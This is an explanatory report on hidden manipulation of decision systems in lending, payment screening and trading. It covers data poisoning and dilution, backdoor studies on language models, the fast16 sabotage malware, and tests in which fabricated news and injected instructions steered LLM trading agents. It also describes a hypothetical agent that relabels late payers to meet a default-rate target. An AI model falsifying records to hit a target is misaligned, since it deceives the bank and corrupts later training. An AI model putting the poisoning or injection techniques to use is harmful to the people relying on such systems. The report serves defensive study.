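# Hidden manipulation of automated decision systems in finance, logistics and policing, and how it can be detected

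## What are decision-support systems, and what would it mean to manipulate one?

A decision-support system is software that produces a score, forecast or recommendation for a person or another program to act on. Banks use these systems to decide who gets a loan, payment companies to decide which transfers to stop, and shippers to plan stock and routes. Some police forces use them to decide where to patrol. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of reported incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term only for systems with a human operator who weighs the recommendation and remains in charge of the final decision. But software approves many small loans without such an operator. The broader definition given first includes these systems too, because a wrong score can do harm whether a person or a program acts on it.

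Manipulating a decision-support system means making it err in a direction that suits someone. This can happen without the system visibly failing. A lender's staff may not notice for years that their software rates one kind of applicant slightly too well, though they will notice within hours if it crashes or starts approving everybody.

Research on this kind of manipulation is called adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way software learns from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists early cases including work on fooling spam filters in 2004 and a 2006 attack on software that learned to recognise computer worms. Real attacks have occurred, but most of the evidence comes from experiments. Hoffmann examined the AI Incident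 Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses, and found that most of the attacks in it took place in experimental settings and did no harm in the real world. The database depends on press reports, so it cannot include manipulations that nobody noticed and is a poor guide to how often they happen.

### From data to decision

Take a bank that scores loan applications, with round figures chosen for easy arithmetic. The bank holds records of past loans. For each loan, X stands for what the bank knew when the application came in: income, existing debts, years in the job, missed payments. Y stands for what happened next, with Y = 1 if the borrower defaulted within twelve months and Y = 0 if not. A training procedure fits a formula to these records. Given a new applicant with characteristics x, the formula returns an estimate of P(Y=1|X=x), the probability of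 default among people with those characteristics. The bank turns the estimate into a score:

score = 1,000 × (1 − estimated probability of default)

An applicant with an estimated risk of 3% therefore scores 970.

The bank sets a threshold to turn the score into a decision. Suppose it earns $500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9,500 on a default. At a default risk of p, lending is profitable on average when 500 × (1 − p) is larger than 9,500 × p, which is when p is below 5%. So the bank approves applications that score above 950 and refuses the rest. As borrowers repay or default, the bank adds the results to its records and retrains the model on them.

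A decision's ground-truth label is the outcome that later shows whether it was right, and the label delay is the time between the decision and the label. Some defaults come to light within months, but the bank cannot count a loan as good until the twelve months are up. It gets no label for the people it turned away. If the model wrongly gives nurses low scores, they borrow elsewhere, and the bank never sees the repayments that could correct their scores.

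Other fields use the same loop. A payment-screening system scores each transfer for signs of fraud or money laundering, and the company holds those that score above a threshold for an analyst to check. In freight, a demand forecast determines how much stock a firm orders and which routes its lorries take. A police force may score places or people for the risk of crime and send officers where the scores are highest.

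### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Every estimate is off by something. For applicant i the error has two parts:

error(i) = b + noise(i)

The noise is random error, which makes the estimate too high for some applicants and too low for others. The constant b is systematic error, which has the same direction every time and so does not average out over many decisions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, its average over 10,000 applications with independent errors shrinks to about 0.02 points (2 divided by the square root of 10,000). If the model also understates everybody's risk by half a point, that error stays at half a point however many applications there are. An applicant with a real risk of 5.4% then gets an estimate of 4.9% on average, and at that estimate the bank approves a loan on which it should expect to lose about $40.

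Decision systems can make systematic errors without anyone intending them. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set the hours of home care for disabled people in a Medicaid programme. Mistakes in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy led to wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Despite complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Errors can also affect some social groups more than others. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a score for defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly marked black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants.

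A model that was right on the day it went live can also go wrong because the world moves. The bank's whole situation is the joint distribution of applications and outcomes, which splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of cases that arrive. For example, if the bank advertises to students, more of its applicants will have short credit histories. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), how cases relate to outcomes. For example, after a large employer closes, people with the same incomes and debts as last year's borrowers may default more often. Some authors use "concept drift" for either kind of change.

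Someone who induces a systematic error can produce figures that match ordinary drift exactly. Suppose that all of a bank's approved loans used to score 980, and that 20 in every 1,000 ended in default. This year 30 do. One explanation is that the bank now lends to riskier people, half of them scoring 980 and half 960. At default rates of 2% and 4%, 500 loans of each kind produce 10 + 20 = 30 defaults. This is covariate drift, and it is visible in the applications. A second explanation is that a recession has raised the default rate at 980 from 2% to 3%, while the applications look the same as before. A third is that a crooked broker has coached 100 of the 1,000 borrowers to file false payslips, which give them a score of 980 although their real risk of default is 12%. The 900 honest borrowers then produce 18 defaults and the coached ones 12, for a total of 30.

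The recession and the broker look the same in the bank's data. In both cases X has not changed, and defaults at a score of 980 have risen from 2% to 3%. A drift detector compares recent data, outputs or errors with a reference period and raises an alarm when they differ enough, but it cannot tell the two cases apart if it receives only X and Y. The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in banking of how far a distribution has moved from its reference, would stay flat in both cases if the bank applied it to applications or scores. Retraining makes matters worse, because the new model learns that people who look like this default at 3% and lowers the 900 honest borrowers' scores to 970 because of the 100 who lied.

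The difference lies outside those columns, and someone could find it by telephoning the employers on the payslips or noticing that a hundred files came through one broker. Fraud often leaves such traces, so an induced error need not look like drift, but someone must have a reason to check. Hoffmann had a related difficulty when sorting incidents by intent. Intent runs along a spectrum, and outsiders rarely see how developers and deployers reached their decisions, so in borderline cases Hoffmann assumed that harm was unintentional unless evidence pointed the other way. That is a fair rule for a researcher, but if a bank follows it every time its default rate rises slightly, a patient manipulator could easily go unnoticed.

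### Epistemic integrity

A recession, a software fault and a crooked broker all damage the epistemic integrity of the bank's system. A system has epistemic integrity if its outputs represent the evidence and its uncertainty faithfully enough to be relied on. A score of 980 meets this standard if people with that score actually default about 2% of the time, and if the bank can tell whether the score is based on thousands of similar borrowers or only five.

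Security specialists use a related concept, data integrity. In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, an August 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer describe integrity as a guarantee that nobody modifies data without authorisation and that every transformation of the data can be verified. They divide it into four areas: the quality and authenticity of what enters a system (input), the correctness of what the system does with it (processing), the correctness of what it stores and transmits (storage), and respect for the setting in which people gave the information (contextual). The broker's payslips are a failure of input integrity, and the Arkansas fault was a failure of processing integrity. The recession example shows that a bank can have data integrity and still lack epistemic integrity, because every payslip is genuine and the software computes what its designers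 intended, yet the scores are wrong.

### The vocabulary of attacks

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It excludes inaccuracy that arises without an adversary, such as errors caused by a recession or a bug. The March 2025 edition, which NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) still list, separates predictive AI, such as the bank's scoring model, from generative AI, such as a language model that reads an applicant's documents and writes a summary for the loan officer.

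The attacker's goal that matters most here is an *integrity violation*, which is deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly at its intended task and produce outputs that serve the attacker. An *availability breakdown* denies other people timely and reliable use of the system, and a *privacy compromise* extracts confidential information from it. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds *misuse enablement*, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

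An attack can happen during training or after deployment. In *evasion*, an attacker alters an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. *Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that a model learns something false. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the *trigger*. An attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned data must tamper with both the training data and the later input. An attacker may also control documents that a language model retrieves while it works. Vassilev and colleagues use *indirect prompt injection* for instructions planted in such documents. *Information injection* means planting false evidence there instead of instructions.

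A small, steady lean fits these categories only loosely. In the taxonomy, poisoning that attacks availability typically degrades a model on all its cases, and Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it because the damage is large. Targeted and backdoor poisoning change the result for a small set of chosen cases. A shift of half a percentage point for every self-employed applicant comes closest to another type they describe, subpopulation poisoning, which affects a whole group with shared features. The usual measure of an attack also fits loosely. This is the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which an attack produces the change that the experiment counts as success. If success means turning a refusal into an approval, an attack that moves a thousand scores from 980 to 975 has a success rate of zero.

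The bank example shows attackers' capabilities most clearly. An applicant who submits a doctored payslip has what the taxonomy calls *testing data control*, the power to alter cases that reach the finished model. When the bank retrains the model on that application, the applicant has also had a small amount of *training data control*. The bank assigns the labels itself, although a borrower can get a good label by repaying. Attacks that work without control over the labels are called *clean-label* attacks. A vendor may have *source code control* or *model control*. Anyone who can submit applications and see the results has *query access*.

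*White-box* attackers know the whole system, *gray-box* attackers know part of it, and *black-box* attackers know little or nothing about its inner workings. A gray-box attacker might know which facts about an applicant the bank feeds into its model, but not the weight the model gives to each. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interfaces open to ordinary users.

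### Who might do it

| Adversary | What they can touch at the bank | What they may want |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants and customers | Their own forms, documents and account behaviour | A loan, a better rate, a payment that goes through |
| Insiders | Training records, labels, thresholds, code | Bribes, bonuses, revenge; for the firm's own managers, an edge over rivals |
| Suppliers | Purchased data, ready-made models, software updates | More sales, or an advantage in another line of business |
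| Criminal groups | Many accounts and identities at once, sometimes a corrupt insider | Money |
| States | Any of the above, with more time and skill | Economic damage, a way round sanctions, intelligence |
| An AI agent acting outside its instructions | Whatever files, tools and permissions its operator gave it | Perhaps only to meet a target |

The right-hand column is inferred from each group's interests. There is much more evidence of what people have actually done for some rows than for others, and the most for ordinary users. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me, which several US state agencies used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to verify fake driving licences through the same service as part of a $2.5 million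 fraud. Vassilev and colleagues, who report both cases, also cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any mathematical optimisation. Users can also manipulate the results other people get. Hoffmann describes trolls who reported minority creators' TikTok videos in large numbers, because enough reports could trigger automatic removal whether or not a video broke the rules.

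The insider may be the firm that runs the system. Naver, Coupang and Amazon India have all been accused of rigging search or recommendation algorithms on their marketplaces to favour their own products. These allegations concern the kind of manipulation this report covers, in which someone biases a ranking that outsiders cannot easily inspect. Hoffmann says that even minor manipulation can do significant harm on platforms with that reach.

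The best-known precedent involving suppliers and states comes from ordinary software. Russian hackers broke into the process SolarWinds used to package its products, and their malicious code went out to 18,000 customers, including nine US federal agencies. According to Schneier on Security, nobody detected it for 14 months. The hackers did not alter credit scores, but the attack shows that a state can reach thousands of organisations through one supplier and stay there for more than a year.

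An AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with tools, is the hardest system to fit into the list. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an adversary could hijack an agent by putting hostile text in a web page or document. But an agent might also go wrong with no outsider involved. Suppose the bank tells an agent to bring down the recorded default rate and gives it permission to edit loan records. The agent could meet the target by relabelling late payers as good ones, which would make the bank's default figures look better than they should, and the false labels would enter the next round of training. No one at the bank asked for the relabelling and no attacker planned it, so the case would fall somewhere between Hoffmann's categories of attack and failure.

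## How can an adversary make such a system err systematically?

To bias the bank's scores, an adversary has to change at least one of five things the scores depend on: the case the system is deciding, outside evidence the system reads, the data a model learns from, the loop that returns new outcomes to the model, and the supplied model or the computer it runs on. These points of entry differ in what access an adversary needs, how many decisions one change affects, and how long the effect lasts.

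### The case at hand

Falsifying the case itself requires the least access, since anyone who can file an application can put false information in it. A single false payslip changes X for one applicant and directly affects only one decision, so it is not a systematic error. But applicants who fall just short of the bank's threshold of 950 all have a reason to lie in the same direction. Someone with an estimate of 5.4% scores 946 and is refused. If overstating their income lowers the estimate by half a percentage point, they score 951 and get the loan.

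Nobody has to organise this. Applicants can try again with slightly different figures, and a broker who has seen hundreds of decisions can tell clients which figures matter. If one applicant in ten lowers their estimated risk by half a percentage point, the average estimate over all applications falls by only 0.05 points, which the bank's staff would probably not notice. If the bank approved a thousand loans with a real risk of 5.4%, it would lose about $40 on each, or $40,000 in total. The error would end if the bank began to check incomes with employers, but the false figures would already be in its records, and it would train its next model on them.

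### Outside evidence

Many systems also use material that comes from neither the applicant nor the bank, such as credit-bureau files, market prices, weather readings and news. To exploit this, an adversary needs a way to add to or change the source. For a credit bureau, that could be a lender's reporting account or a break-in, but for the open web, publishing a page may be enough. Suppose the bank has a language model read the news about each applicant's employer and add a percentage point to the estimated risk if the employer seems to be in trouble. Without access to the bank's systems, an adversary publishes a false report that a hospital group is about to close. If the model treats the report as true, the bank refuses every applicant employed by that group whose estimated risk would otherwise have been between 4% and 5%.

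In information injection, one false item affects every case that draws on it, so the resulting errors lean in one direction. They continue until someone corrects the source or the system stops retrieving it. A false price might last only seconds before other exchanges contradict it, while a false report on a little-read site could stay up for years. Because information injection uses no instructions, a filter that searches for hidden commands will miss it. An adversary could mislead a trading agent with fake news in this way.

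### The training data

Poisoned training data changes the model itself, so one act can affect every later decision. The adversary needs some way to get records into the data but does not need to see or alter the rest. The simplest thing a system can learn is a rate. Suppose a payment company's model blocks a category of payment, say transfers to newly opened accounts, when its recorded fraud rate exceeds 2%. Analysts check the blocked payments and record a verdict on each, so attempts count even while the block is on. The category has 300 frauds in 10,000 payments:

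300 ÷ 10,000 = 3%

The model therefore blocks it. A gang then sends 6,000 harmless payments between accounts it controls. The analysts correctly mark them as genuine, and the rate becomes

300 ÷ (10,000 + 6,000) = 1.875%

The model unblocks the category, although none of the fraud has stopped. The gang needed only 5,000 payments, because 300 ÷ 15,000 is exactly 2% and the model blocks a category only above 2%.

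Every record the gang added is true, so a search for false labels would find nothing. This is called a clean-label attack. It does leave other traces, because the number of frauds is still 300 and the category has grown by 60%. A company that tracked the number of frauds as well as the rate would see that the danger had not fallen, although the gang could make the growth less obvious by spreading its payments over several months.

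Dilution gets more expensive as the data grows. If F is the number of recorded frauds, N the number of recorded payments and t the threshold, the gang needs m harmless payments, where

m = F ÷ t − N

If there are ten times as many frauds and ten times as many payments on record, an attacker needs 50,000 harmless payments instead of 5,000. Researchers who studied the poisoning of large language models used to assume, similarly, that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which for the largest models is an impractical amount of writing.

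Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They normally used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, but also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each body of text and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

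The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at all four model sizes. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the text, the share used in an earlier experiment, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

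Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in other experiments. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data. In fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

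This does not show that 250 documents could quietly corrupt a loan model. Gibberish is easy to measure in an experiment, but a loan officer who received it instead of a summary would notice at once. The team left open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. They put the poison into the training text themselves, relying on earlier work which argued that attackers can alter enough of the public web. They did not test whether a backdoor from this first stage of training survives the later stages that models go through before release. Further clean training slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a backdoor can survive those later stages in models of up to 4 billion parameters, with poison making up 0.1% of the text.

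The figure of 250 also shouldn't be applied to a small, steady bias because clean data can counteract such a bias. A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so almost nothing there counteracts the poisoned documents. But clean loan records include many self-employed people who repaid. To bias the model against all self-employed applicants, an attacker would have to outweigh those records, so the number of false ones needed should grow with the data, as it does for the gang. The finding probably carries over best to a bias about one rare name or phrase. Souly and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment of this kind, in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words as negative. If a model with that flaw summarised news about a company for investors, every summary could be biased in the same direction.

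### The retraining loop

Each time a bank retrains its model on its own results, adversaries get a new chance to manipulate it. They only need to be customers, because customers produce the outcomes the model learns from. How long the resulting error lasts depends on its direction.

Suppose the model estimates nurses' risk from their past default rate, and 40 of 1,000 loans to nurses ended in default, a rate of 4%. An adversary could make nurses look safer by having accomplices pose as nurses, borrow and repay. 333 such loans would lower the rate to 3%. The bank would keep lending to real nurses, who would still default at 4%. Once the accomplices stopped, the estimate would start to rise again as the labels arrived, a year after each lending decision.

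A rival lender might instead want the bank to turn good customers away. If accomplices posing as nurses take out 16 loans and default on all of them, the recorded default rate rises to 56 in 1,016, or 5.5%. That is above the bank's 5% limit, so it stops lending to nurses and no longer sees the repayments that could lower the estimate. An error towards refusal is far cheaper to cause in this example, and it can last as long as the false defaults stay in the training data, whereas an error towards approval tends to correct itself after the label delay.

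The payment gang's advantage, by contrast, is temporary. With 16,000 payments on record, it can commit only 20 more frauds before the rate passes 2% and the block returns. After that, it has to send 49 harmless payments for each additional fraud. If the company calculates the rate over the last 90 days only, the first 6,000 payments will also drop out of the calculation, and the gang will have to replace them. A similar sustained effort might also work against a drift detector that keeps updating its baseline.

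### The supplied model or the computer it runs on

An adversary who controls the model or the computer it runs on does not need false data. This access is harder to get, because it requires a job at the vendor, control of the vendor's updates (as in the SolarWinds attack), or administrator rights on the bank's computers. The adversary can then change the model's parameters, the code that turns an estimate into a score, or the score before it reaches the screen, and can do so for every applicant or only for some. The effect lasts until someone replaces the corrupted part. If that part is the computer, retraining the model on clean data will not help, because the computer will alter the new model's results too.

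In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne disclosed malware that worked in this way. Its main components carry build dates of July and August 2005, according to *fast16* (2026), a report by the company's research team, SentinelLABS. The malware altered the results of engineering software. The programs it attacked calculate from physical equations and use no learned model or training data, but it introduced the kind of error that matters for decision-support systems.

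Its central component is a driver, software that runs deep inside the operating system. The driver loads when the computer starts and watches for programs built with a particular compiler, the tool that turns source code into a finished program. As the computer reads such a program from disk, the driver compares it with 101 patterns and changes the instructions that match. Most of the changes redirect the program, but one is a block of arithmetic that rescales numbers the program is working on, so that it runs normally but gives a wrong answer.

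A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* set out when the tampering happens and how large it is. The malware acts only in simulations of high explosives, and only when the simulated material reaches a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Simulations of car crashes, another common use of the same software, would come out right. The condition does the job of a backdoor's trigger, although nobody trained anything. In one of the three mechanisms that Symantec describes, the program then reports less stress in the material than it has calculated, along a slope that would reach 1% of the true value at a density of 60. If the slope is a straight line, the share of the true value that remains at density d is

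share = 1 − 0.99 × (d − 30) ÷ 30

The program outputs about 97% of the true stress at a density of 31 and about 90% at 33, with the error growing gradually from zero. Another mechanism abruptly cut some values to a tenth.

The malware also copied itself to other machines on the local network, through shared folders and Windows remote administration tools. SentinelLABS points out that an engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on another machine at the same site would then probably get the same wrong answer. The malware did not install itself on any computer that had one of 18 security products. It was built to stay inside the local network, which would have made it harder for outsiders to find.

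All of this comes from the code, but the target is partly inferred. SentinelLABS at first had three candidate programs, used for crash tests, building structures and water flow. In an independent analysis from the same month, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, Reversemode considered the crash-test program, LS-DYNA, the most likely target but found no solid evidence. Reversemode guessed that the aim was to make materials look stronger than they were. Symantec then confirmed LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, as targets and concluded that the attackers were targeting simulations of nuclear detonations. The inference is strong because, according to Symantec, uranium reaches a density of 30 g/cm³ only under the shock compression of an implosion device.

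It is less certain which country ran the simulations. The journalist Kim Zetter, in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, reports that nuclear experts are certain it was Iran. But the physicist David Albright, whom she quotes, says that although the timing, the access and the focus on uranium point to Iran, he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

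The evidence about who wrote fast16 is indirect. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed drivers that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with a note beside fast16 that there was nothing to see and they should carry on. Zetter takes this as a sign that the United States, Israel or another ally wrote the malware. The list shows that the NSA knew of fast16 and wanted its operators to leave it alone, which fits her reading but does not establish who wrote the malware.

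Zetter also disputes SentinelLABS's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to damage Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet's developers were already registering internet domains for it in November 2005, so she thinks the two operations took place around the same time.

The effect is the least understood part of the case. SentinelLABS suggested that errors of this kind could slow research, weaken engineered systems or even contribute to catastrophic damage. Albright doubts that the false figures ever led to a physical accident. He thinks the engineers would have believed that their designs were failing and wasted time on a nonexistent problem. He also thinks a drop of 1% to 5% would not have looked odd on their graphs. Under the straight-line formula, the drop passes 5% at a density of about 31.5, so it would have been easier to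 notice in simulations that went much further. Symantec adds that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, because the malware changed some outputs but not related ones.

The victims may have noticed the errors. The malware contains separate sets of rules for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added one set for an older version after a set for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have seen something wrong, blamed the software and gone back to the earlier version, which the attackers then targeted too. This assumes that the attackers added the rules in the order in which they appear. Zetter reports that it is unclear whether the victims ever found the malware. Someone uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in October 2017, and when SentinelLABS published its report, only one of the service's scanning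 engines flagged the file, with limited confidence.

### What AI changes for the attacker

AI helps with some of these attacks more than others, most clearly those that need fabricated text. Hu and colleagues had a language model write the poisoned documents for their experiment. To vary the subject and form, they gave it 20 technical fields with 500 topics in each, and up to 50 styles, such as a forum answer or a manual page. The poisoned documents made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or about 100 million tokens, which a small team could hardly have written by hand. Hu and colleagues assumed that the documents would get into the training data, so they did not test whether a company's filters would have stopped them. Generated text also does not help the payment gang much, since making 6,000 harmless payments requires accounts and money.

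AI is also getting better at breaking into computers, which matters most for attacks on the supplied model or the machine. AISI measures this by the length of the security tasks that AI models can complete on their own, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. The measure requires an 80% success rate within 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends, though it was unclear whether a faster trend had begun.

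Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a company, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The test took place in a controlled environment, so the result is better evidence of the skill that attackers can now obtain than of how they would fare against a bank whose security staff were watching.

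Besides breaking in, the people who made fast16 had to know which equations the engineers were using, which numbers to change and by how much. Someone who wanted to bias a bank's scores would need to know which half-point shifts would be profitable and which would set off an alarm. AI may help with this too. Zetter reports that the researchers who identified fast16 had tried for years to work out what it did, and succeeded after they turned to AI. An attacker could use AI in the same way to study a lender's scoring software. It would be harder to find out what the target's staff were doing. Symantec's researchers think that fast16's developers may have received fresh intelligence whenever the engineers changed versions, which would have required an informant or lasting access to the network.

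## How could systems that trade, lend and screen payments be manipulated?

False reports could move financial markets long before language models began to trade. At 1:07 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account that two explosions had hit the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Dow Jones index fell by about 143 points, or 1%, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the drop took $136.5 billion off the S&P 500. The agency declared the tweet false at 1:12 (Associated Press, 2013), and prices soon recovered.

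It is hard to say how much of the selling came from programs. MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) blamed "hair-trigger trading algorithms", but Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, know of no published estimate of how many automated readers took part. The case shows that one false sentence from a trusted account can move prices, whether people or programs do the selling. Checking the agency's own news wire would have helped, because the message never appeared there, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*.

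People have also used false reports to make money. In May 2015 somebody filed a fake takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon in EDGAR, the public filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Avon's shares rose 20% that day, and the SEC later froze the profits, according to a press release cited in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026). CU Boulder (2025) describes a false report about the property company Farmland Partners. Before the report came out, the people behind it had bet that the company's share price would fall.

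### One public post

Wang and Saxena, of Texas A&M University, tested how far an attacker could steer a trading agent using only a public account. Their attacker could not trade, break into a news agency, or see the agent's instructions or model. Such an attack is the simplest form of information injection. The broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts in 2026, so these agents are no longer only research projects.

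The agent consists of 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. It receives a stock's recent prices, technical indicators calculated from them, the state of the account and a block of news. It decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. Wang and Saxena recorded its decision on each of 15 US stocks with ordinary news, then added a fabricated news item and ran the agent again. They counted the manipulation as successful if the action or the number of shares changed.

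The study tested 25 fabricated texts ten times each on every stock, for 3,750 runs. Another 3,000 runs, for comparison, used texts that tried to give the agent new instructions. Further tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions.

The injected instructions changed 14% of decisions, and the fabricated news changed 62%. A quarter of the instruction texts tried to make the agent misuse tools it didn't have. Excluding those texts raises the rate for instructions to 16%, still far below the rate for news. The agent had a fixed trading policy, and commands to ignore it usually failed. A false report that the chief executive had been arrested didn't have to override the policy, because acting on news was already part of it. A model that does well on tests of resistance to injected instructions may therefore still trade on false news.

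Concrete false claims worked best, at 79%, and vague talk of a change in sentiment worked worst, at 51%. Two texts, one about an arrested chief executive and one about a finance chief who resigned over inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. They still did so when Wang and Saxena added the company's name, which a real post would include.

The effect depended heavily on signs of credibility. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from the report of the arrest, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. They tested each text on only one stock, with five runs per version, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The result may not apply to other systems either. Wang and Saxena point out that when Yuan Lu and Yukuan Zhang planted false articles among the sources of forecasting systems, the claimed publisher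 made no difference.

If the agent relies on such signs, a filter that checks only the text will struggle to catch false reports, because genuine breaking news has the same signs. A true report of an arrest and a false one can be identical word for word. A defender needs evidence from outside the text to tell them apart, such as a second independent source or a company filing.

The attack's success also depended on what the agent would otherwise have done. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the real indicators in the same input, which already supported the purchase. The average success rate also varied by stock, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, a wider gap than between the best and worst kinds of text. An attacker might therefore gain more from choosing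 the right stock than from improving the text.

### How much the 62% means

These figures count any change in the decision as a success, even one that doesn't help the attacker. But in a separate test built around realistic company and market events, the new decision matched the direction of the fake news in 87% of successful runs. In most of the rest, bad news made the agent cancel a purchase without selling anything. The agent also gave the same answers when Wang and Saxena repeated the ordinary inputs 150 times without an attack, so chance variation does not explain the result. They acknowledge that they did not separately test the effect of adding a harmless block of text.

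The agent is a crude trader. Once it owned a stock, it decided to sell whether the position was winning or losing, so the attacks had no measured effect on those decisions. Wang and Saxena chose a small model because speed and low cost matter when trading on news, but larger models resisted some attacks better. On five stocks and five of the strongest texts, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% with GPT-4o-mini to 44% with GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, and 45% with GPT-5, which reasons at more length before answering. The report of the arrest had no effect on GPT-5's decisions for two stocks, but on the other three it still worked in at least a third of runs. Results may differ for newer models.

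The result can also depend on how the experimenters present the fake item. In most runs, they labelled it as adversarial. With that label, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision, but when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline, the model changed its decision in 46% of runs. A bank that tested the model only with labelled attacks could wrongly conclude that it was immune.

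These tests simulated trading with historical prices and no real money. In an account with $10,000 of the holder's own money, a single fake news item hardly changed the final balance. Wang and Saxena then repeated the attack throughout a two-month period on six stocks. Persistent good news left the victims $1,309 better off on average, mainly because one stock rose strongly, while persistent bad news cost them $309. Each fake item in the good-news campaign led to orders worth about $16,000, including borrowed money. The attacker chose the direction of the trades, but the victim's gain or loss depended on how the market moved, so an owner who judged the agent by its profits might not have noticed the attack.

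An attacker would need money and a brokerage account to profit, and the attacker Wang and Saxena describe has neither. They estimate that someone who bought the stock before the agents did might earn around $10 for each agent that read the post. The estimate assumes a thinly traded stock, so it is probably too high for the large companies in the experiment.

### More agents, different results

Some trading systems divide the work among several language models. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks, using one text for each of five kinds of attack. A single agent changed its decision 75% of the time in this test.

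A hierarchical arrangement worked best, reducing the attack's success rate to 9%. Three analyst models separately assessed the company, the price indicators and market sentiment, and a fourth model combined their reports and passed a summary to a trader. A simple chain, from a news analyst to a risk evaluator to a trader, reduced the rate to 28%. But when three analysts debated for two rounds and the trader read the whole exchange, the rate was 74%, almost the same as for the single agent.

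The false story appeared in the analysts' or other intermediate reports in every run of all three arrangements. In the hierarchical arrangement, the trader received it in a hedged summary alongside evidence that did not support it, and usually did not act. More opinions do not help much if they are all based on the same false item. In the debate arrangement, for example, the analysts discussed the story until they seemed to agree on it.

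A system that ignores false news is useful only if it still acts on true news. Wang and Saxena tested whether the hierarchical arrangement was simply passive, and found that it traded as often as the single agent when there was no attack. But both traded on only one stock in eight, so the test could have missed a smaller difference. The test also used an ordinary feed, so it provides little evidence of how the arrangement would respond to news of a real arrest.

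### Altered headlines

Before *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026), researchers had attacked trading software through its inputs. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), they made tiny changes to the stream of price data. In IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, they fooled prediction models by quoting an influential tweet with a word or two changed. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov went further by measuring how much money a complete trading system would lose.

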